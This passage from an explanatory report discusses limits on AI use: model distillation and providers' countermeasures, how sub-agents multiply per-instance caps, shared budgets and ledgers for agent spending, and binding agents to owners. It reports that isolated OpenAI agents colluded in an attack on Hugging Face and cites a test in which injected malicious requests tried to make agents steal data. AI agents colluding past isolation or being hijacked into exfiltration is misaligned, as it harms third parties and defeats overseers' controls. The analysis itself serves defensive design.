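The law gives providers limited help. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale as of June 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026). Using a stolen card is a crime, but the culprit may be a proxy service in another country. Providers therefore rely mostly on their own controls.

When Anthropic detects signs of use from an unsupported country or unauthorised resale, it can require the account's owner to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on the types of account fraudsters had used most often, which were those for students, security researchers and start-ups.

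Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but many of those checked may be honest. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detection system flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and 1 per cent of the honest ones. The provider would then ask for documents from 22,500 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones, so more than four in five requests would go to honest customers. Some of these customers may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and thieves could steal the copies of their documents that the provider holds.

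Identity checks also miss borrowed and stolen identities. Proxy services use access keys stolen from real companies, so the name on the account is genuine. If the provider closes the account, the victim loses access.

For sensitive biological research, Anthropic wants to check customers' institutions and keep some of their data, because a request alone often does not reveal its purpose. Some customers' contracts provide that nobody stores their requests, which protects confidential work. The life-science platform used a service with such terms, through which its researchers could still reach Claude after Anthropic closed the operator's accounts. A provider can later compare requests across accounts only if it stores them, but storing them would expose confidential material to leaks and legal demands.

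### Sharing signs of abuse

The three agencies recommend that model providers, cloud companies and aggregators compare their observations. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange data on attempts to copy their models, according to The Insider. The White House said the same month that it planned to share information about such campaigns and help companies coordinate.

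If one provider identifies a payment card or network behind a campaign, the others can search their own records for it. This can reveal a campaign whose traffic at any one provider is too small to attract attention, but only while the operators reuse the same cards and networks. Sharing signs of abuse does not add up each customer's use across providers, which would require tracking the activity of millions of people who are not suspected of anything.

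When providers share warnings, one provider's mistake can also spread to the others. A customer wrongly flagged by one company can usually switch to a competitor, but may have no alternative if all the large providers act on the same warning. Providers can limit the harm by sharing technical details instead of customers' conversations, and by checking a warning against their own evidence before closing an account.

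### Legitimate resellers

An honest aggregator with 10,000 customers can look much like a transfer station, because it sends many unrelated requests through a few accounts and the provider may know nothing about the people behind them. If the provider gives the aggregator one customer's allowance, its users will soon run out, but an allowance high enough for all of them means a single principal can hide among them.

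The provider could require the aggregator to attach a permanent code for each customer, without revealing names, and then cap each code. But it would have to trust the aggregator to give each customer only one code, even though the aggregator earns money from every customer it accepts, as the broker Karvy did in India. The provider could audit the aggregator, but a small reseller might not be able to afford the checks, and large ones may not want a supplier that also competes with them to learn about their customers.

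### Making the answers worth less

A provider can also make each exchange less useful to someone training a rival model. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the answers less useful as training data. This works no matter how many accounts someone uses, and Anthropic does not need to know who owns them. Honest developers who want to see how the model reached an answer also get less information.

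The agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Providers would not tell these customers, which keeps distillers from noticing and changing accounts, but an honest customer under suspicion could rely on a worse answer without knowing it. Identity checks at least give such a customer a chance to dispel the suspicion.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told CNBC that distillation is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down. According to Klein, some organisations, including Moonshot, create tens or even hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. One warning sign is an account sending thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and another is many new accounts appearing at once. Operators can avoid the first sign by dividing their requests among more accounts, but this makes the second more likely unless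 they open those accounts slowly and well in advance.

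## Limits on each AI agent instance

An AI *agent* is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file search or a payment service. Operators often cap the steps that each running copy of an agent, called an *instance*, may take or the money it may spend. But an agent can also start other agents, called *sub-agents*, and give each one part of the task. If the cap applies to each instance, every sub-agent gets a new allowance.

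Salomon had to use its customers' names to get past its limit, and the Panchal family had to invent 15,000 people. An AI agent creates additional identities in the ordinary course of its work, and its owner may not know how many there are.

### How often agents start other agents

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 160 accounting tasks, such as reconciling two sets of records. In one part of the test, eight models ran in software that let them start sub-agents, which could read files in parallel with the main agent.

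| Model | Runs with sub-agents | Average sub-agents per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Muse Spark 1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 |

The models did not do this to get around a limit. Each task had a budget of 5 million *tokens*, the pieces of text that providers use to measure and bill a model's work. When a run used up its budget, the software cancelled any sub-agents still working, so starting more of them did not significantly increase the run's allowance.

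The sub-agents did not clearly improve the results either. Claude Fable 5 used them most and scored 0.8 points lower with them than in simpler software without them. GLM-5.2 delegated nearly as often and gained half a point. Only Grok 4.5's gain, 7.5 points, was larger than chance could explain. Benchek and colleagues conclude that delegating is more a trait of the model than a way to raise scores. The two kinds of software also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sub-agents.

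### From one instance to 31

Suppose an online service allows each agent instance 100 actions an hour. If an agent starts five sub-agents and each of them starts five more, the resulting 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 instances may take 3,100 actions an hour. If the last 25 each started five more, 156 instances could take 15,600 actions an hour. In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once. Under the same limit, that many agents could take 3 million actions an hour.

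Two honest customers can end up with very different limits just because they chose different models. In the accounting test, Claude Fable 5 averaged 5.9 instances per run, counting the main agent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged at most 1.4. If the cap were 100 actions per hour for each instance and every instance worked for a full hour, the first customer could take 590 actions and the second at most 140.

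In the earlier cases, splitting was worthwhile only if the extra allowance was worth more than the cost of the identity plus the expected penalty. A sub-agent costs almost nothing to add, because a single command starts it and the owner mostly pays for work they wanted done anyway. If the rules allow sub-agents, there is also no expected penalty.

The operator could cap the number of sub-agents per agent and the number of generations. With caps of five sub-agents and two generations, no customer could exceed 3,100 actions an hour, but an agent working alone would still be limited to 100. Lowering the hourly cap to keep the total at 100 would leave each instance three actions an hour, too few for a lone agent to do much.

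### One budget for an agent and its sub-agents

A *shared budget* is one allowance that covers an agent and every agent it starts. With a shared budget of 100 actions an hour, the 31 instances may take 100 actions an hour in total. They can all draw on a common pool, or each agent can pass part of its allowance to the agents it starts.

In the table, the first agent keeps 25 actions and gives 15 to each of its five sub-agents. Each sub-agent keeps 5 and gives 2 to each of its own five sub-agents.

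| Generation | Instances | Actions kept by each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Its sub-agents | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Their sub-agents | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| All | 31 | | 100 |

When the software gives a sub-agent part of its parent's allowance of actions, it has to subtract that amount from the parent's allowance at the same moment. Otherwise both agents could use the same allowance. When the sub-agent finishes, whatever it hasn't used goes back to its parent.

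A spending budget is harder to share than a limit on actions, because the exact cost of a model request is unknown until the answer is complete. The software therefore reserves the most that a request could cost before sending it, and does not send it if the budget cannot cover that amount. For example, if a budget holds 100 cents and a request could cost up to 12, the software reserves 12, leaving 88 for everyone else. If the provider then charges 4 cents, the software returns the other 8, and the budget stands at 96.

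The right budget depends on the model as well as the task. Benchek and colleagues varied how much a single agent without sub-agents could spend on each accounting task. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8 per cent with 1 dollar and 55.2 per cent with 50 dollars. Muse Spark 1.1, which costs much less per token, already scored 47.2 per cent with 1 dollar and gained less than five points from the larger budget. Setting the same 1-dollar budget for every customer would hardly affect those using Muse Spark 1.1 but would severely limit those using Claude Fable 5.

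### Sixty-three overruns

Software for building agents often has no spending budget, or has one that fails. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 21 projects between 2023 and April 2026, based on evidence from GitHub, where programmers share code and users report faults. The largest loss, reported by one user, was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which had got stuck in a loop.

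Khan also lists 47 related entries, such as requests for missing budget controls and developers' admissions that their software lacked them. Of all 110 entries, 27 involve agents that kept retrying, 12 involve software without a proper overall budget, and 11 involve sub-agents. These counts are rough. When a second person classified the entries independently, agreement on the causes was only 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher, at 0.84, on whether an entry was a fault report, a feature request or a developer's comment.

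The collection shows that overruns recur in many projects but not how common they are, because Khan found them by searching for terms such as "budget" and "runaway". As a check, he examined 20 popular projects chosen without those terms and found similar reports in 12, although only one person classified the reports.

A retry loop can defeat a limit on each request because each attempt costs little. A limit on the number of steps doesn't control the cost either, since one step may cost many times as much as another. Khan ran an agent that kept retrying, with a budget of 2 cents, in five existing arrangements. All five overspent in each of 30 runs. Three limited only steps or turns. The other two tracked the cost but checked it only after each request, so they couldn't stop the request that broke the budget.

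The accounting software that allowed sub-agents guarded against loops more simply, by refusing any request identical to an earlier one. An agent that changes one detail each time would get past this check. The check might also stop an agent with a good reason to repeat a request, for example to see whether a file has changed.

### Three requests at the same moment

Sub-agents can overspend a shared budget even when each one checks it first, just as two people with cards for the same bank account could both see that it holds $60 and then each spend $40. Software prevents this with a *lock*, which makes each sub-agent wait until the previous one has checked the balance and reserved its share.

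Khan tested this with three sub-agents that each tried to send one request at the same time. The table gives amounts in thousandths of a cent. Each request cost 23, but the software allowed for a cost of 31.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Requests sent | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Common pool, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 |
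| Equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents read a balance of 60 before any had recorded its spending, and together they used 69. With a lock, the first reserved 31, leaving 29, too little for another reservation. With equal shares, each sub-agent had 20 and could not reserve 31. Two requests would have used only 46, so both safe methods allowed less work than the budget could have covered.

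The version without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, but Khan had set the model to answer almost identically each time, so the repetitions show how the fault works but not how often it occurs in practice. With a budget of 100, the same program would have stayed within its limit, and its programmer might not have noticed the mistake.

Khan's remedy uses the programming language Rust, which can treat a budget as an object with only one owner at a time. Code in which two sub-agents use the same piece of the budget does not compile. A correct lock keeps spending within the limit just as well, but a programmer can forget to use one.

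He also tried the method in Rig, an existing Rust framework for agents. Four sub-agents spent 4.00 cents from a shared pool of 5 cents. They drew from the pool first come, first served, and completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 requests, so one sub-agent completed almost half of them. A shared pool limits the total but does not give every sub-agent enough for its part. This was a single deployment with one provider and one kind of work.

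In a test with a single agent, the software carried out 22 of 40 tasks and refused 18, spending 4.04 of 5 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents was probably too little for another reservation, because the average task cost about 0.18 cents and the software reserved 5.64 times the actual cost, or about 1.04 cents.

High estimates are expensive for customers who pay in advance. By Khan's calculation, a business with 1,000 runs a day at 50 cents each would reserve $3,000 a day to spend $500. The software can have the provider count the tokens in each request, which brings the reservation down almost to the actual cost but delays each request by about one to two seconds.

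Khan proves that, in a mathematical model of the system, spending stays within the budget if estimates are never too low and the provider respects the limit on answer length and reports its charges correctly. Models that reason before answering break the condition on answer length, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit does not cover. Khan leaves open whether the compiled program keeps every property of the source code, though he saw no overspending in his tests. The method covers only agents inside one running program.

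### A reply that never arrives

When agents run on several computers, messages between them can get lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how this breaks a budget that looks correct. A coordinating agent has a budget of two payments and allots one each to two workers, A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a while the coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back A's allowance and gives it to B, which makes another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three.

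The coordinator gets no reply whether the payment failed or it succeeded and the confirmation got lost, so waiting longer does not solve the problem. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the allowance reserved until the recipient reports what happened. If the recipient confirms the payment, the allowance counts as spent. If it certifies that it never accepted the request and never will, the allowance can return to the pool. If nobody can establish what happened, the system may write off the allowance, but it never lets anyone use it again.

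Their ledger puts every unit of the budget in exactly one of six categories:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

Allowances "in transit" are moving from one computer to another, and neither computer can use them. A unit changes from "reserved" to "uncertain" just before the request is sent, so if a crash follows, there is a record that the request may have reached the recipient.

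Retries cause a related problem, because if A hears nothing and sends its payment request again, the recipient may pay twice. The usual protection is to give each request a unique number, so that a recipient who sees the number again returns the earlier answer. But this does not stop two requests with different numbers from using the same unit of the budget, so Zhu and Wang tie each number to particular units. They also require each unit to have a single owner when several agents pass their results to one reviewer, who might otherwise count the same inherited allowance twice.

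No protocol can keep the last unit of a budget available everywhere at all times without risking overspending. Suppose two groups of agents lose contact when one payment is left, and each can make it without asking the other. If both receive a request to pay, both will pay and exceed the budget, because neither can tell whether the other has received one. To prevent this, the system must either assign the last payment to one group in advance or let both refuse until they are back in contact. Dividing the budget in advance lets agents keep working while disconnected, but one group may run out while another has plenty left.

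Zhu and Wang's proofs rely on the strong assumption that every protected action passes through a gateway that checks the agent's permit, recognises repeated requests and can later report what happened to each request. An agent with its own password for the payment service could bypass the gateway. If a service issues receipts but does not recognise repeated requests, payments with uncertain outcomes can permanently use up the budget. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger may add up while real spending exceeds the recorded total.

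They used software to search a limited version of the design for sequences of events that break the rules. They also ran two programs with a shared database and crashed them at moments likely to cause errors. The budget held, and the checks detected a deliberately faulty version that refunded allowances after a timeout. They did not test the design in a working business.

### Starting a new session

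*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies budgets to authority as well as to money. At the start of a session, software outside the model sets limits on computing costs, irreversible actions and the number of times agents may pass work on. These limits can only shrink as work moves from one agent to the next, and whatever a parent agent has already used counts against each new agent it starts. If a session allows 100 units and an agent has used 40, any sub-agent it starts has at most 60.

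Muruaga proves that no agent in such a chain can do more damage than the one that started it. This alone does not limit the combined total of several sub-agents with the same parent, since two with 60 units each would have 120 together. To prevent this, the software must keep one running total for the session and update it before each action.

A record of the whole session also reveals a kind of splitting that a numerical cap misses. An agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to send email, but not to send out what it has read. If the software checked each agent separately, one sub-agent could read the file and another could send the message. Muruaga's system checks each action against what has already happened in the session. In a test that inserted malicious requests into an agent's work, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. In another test, it lowered agents' success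 rate on legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. These experiments simulated attackers who hijack an agent, not owners who want to exceed a limit.

The system relies on the assumption that an attacker cannot act across sessions, but an owner can start a new session and get a new budget. Someone who splits a cash deposit over two days avoids the bank's daily total in the same way. An operator can fix this by counting all of a customer's sessions together, as long as the customer has only one account with that operator.

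### Agents from many operators

A website may receive requests from the agents of thousands of operators. Each operator can keep a budget for its own customers, but the site has no access to those budgets, and no shared ledger covers all operators. The site's only information is what each agent tells it and how the agent behaves.

The number of AI agents on a site can be a misleading guide to the number of people behind them. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed online and traced about 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. If the site had allowed every agent ten votes a day, the average owner could have cast 880. A few owners may have had most of the agents, and the number of people may be too high if some of them registered more than once.

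Agents under separate limits can also cooperate without a common owner directing them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated and took part together in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

A site could try to link agents by their behaviour, as Anthropic did with accounts, but this is less reliable with agents. Thousands of unrelated people may use the same model, so their agents behave similarly, while one person can run agents on several models that behave quite differently. Requests from the 31 instances in the example could look less alike than requests from 31 unrelated customers.

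### Counting credentials, instances and people

Any number of instances can use the same access key at once, so the key does not show the service how many agents are using it.

Even a perfect count of instances would not mean much, because a programmer can give the same job to one fast agent or to 31 slow ones. An agent can also stop and restart as a new instance with the same notes and goal. A per-instance limit therefore favors some ways of writing a program over others that do the same work.

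Proof of personhood does not solve this problem. Pseudonym parties work because nobody can attend two at the same time, but copies of a program can take a test in a thousand places at once, each doing as well as the original. A test that requires computing power measures how much hardware the owner has, as Douceur found for ordinary computers, but not how many owners there are.

A person could prove that they are human and then give the resulting credential to their agents, but the credential would not show how many agents were using it or whether the person knew what the agents were doing. For a limit to work, the service has to know which person or company each agent acts for.

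### Binding agents to a person or company

In *AESP* (2026), Wang proposes a system in which a person derives an identity for each of their agents from a single secret master key. A signed certificate ties the agent to its owner and the owner's rules. Before an agent makes a payment, separate software checks it against these rules, including a limit on each transaction and an overall budget. If the payment fails a check, the owner has to approve it on their device. Raising a spending limit requires biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint.

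Wang has built the software and set out how to evaluate it. One target is to block at least 90 per cent of unauthorised payments while holding up no more than 5 per cent of legitimate ones. The design assumes that agents can reach the signing software only through these checks.

This lets an owner control their own agents, but it isn't enough for a shop that wants to limit each customer, because the owner can create another master key and nothing in that key shows that it belongs to the same person. Someone the shop trusts, such as a government or a bank, has to confirm that each person has only one master key.

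Even with reliable identities, someone has to track total usage. Zhu and Wang give the example of AIP, a system of signed permissions that records who authorised each agent. A permission can carry a spending limit in dollars, but the limit applies to each permission separately. If an agent passes the same limit to two sub-agents, the signatures do not stop each from spending the full amount.

#### Privacy

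If every agent had a permanent identity, websites could compare records and find out most of what a person does online. Wang's system avoids this by using a new payment address for each transaction, so outsiders cannot tell from the addresses which payments belong together unless the owner later moves the money back into one place. Until then, shops also cannot use the addresses to add up one customer's purchases.

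A compromise would be to give each person one permanent code per website, like the single pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick proposed for each group of forums. A shop could then count all the purchases by a customer's agents, but two shops could not use the codes to link their records. The organisation that issues the codes would still need to identify everyone, and a thief might steal its records or a government might demand them.

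#### Exclusion

Some people have no accepted identity document, and others have good reasons not to show one. Students and hobbyists may run free agent software on their own computers, with no operator to vouch for them. A website that admits only agents with a verified owner shuts these people out. It could instead give all unverified agents a small shared allowance, but one person with many agents could use it up, just as a heavy user can use up the limit for households that share an internet address.

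Verification also does not settle how much a company should be allowed to do. A firm with 10,000 employees needs more than one person's allowance, but if every company gets the same amount, an owner can get more by registering more companies. Futures market regulators handle this by adding up the accounts that one person controls. An online service would need ownership records from many countries to do the same for companies it has never dealt with.

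#### Several operators

Suppose a restaurant booking site allows each person ten reservations a month, and someone uses agents from three operators. If each operator confirms the customer's identity with its own customer number, the site counts the customer as three people and accepts up to 30 reservations. It can combine the three counts only if all three operators use the same identifier for that person on that site.

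A limit across many sites is harder to enforce, because no single site sees all the activity. The operators could divide the person's allowance in advance, but they would have to guess how much the person will do through each of them. Or they could check a common ledger before every action, but this would create a detailed record of the person's activity and stop their agents whenever the ledger was unavailable. The impossibility result of Zhu and Wang applies here too, since operators that lose contact with each other cannot all offer the last unit without risking going over the limit.

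The operators would also need to report honestly, although each earns more when its customers do more. Karvy had a similar incentive when it opened accounts for invented investors. A verified person can still lend their identity to someone else's agents, as Elite Events' workers lent the firm their ticket accounts. Binding makes this riskier for the lender, because a person with only one verified identity could lose access for all of their own agents, while someone who lends out a spare account can open another if the operator closes it.
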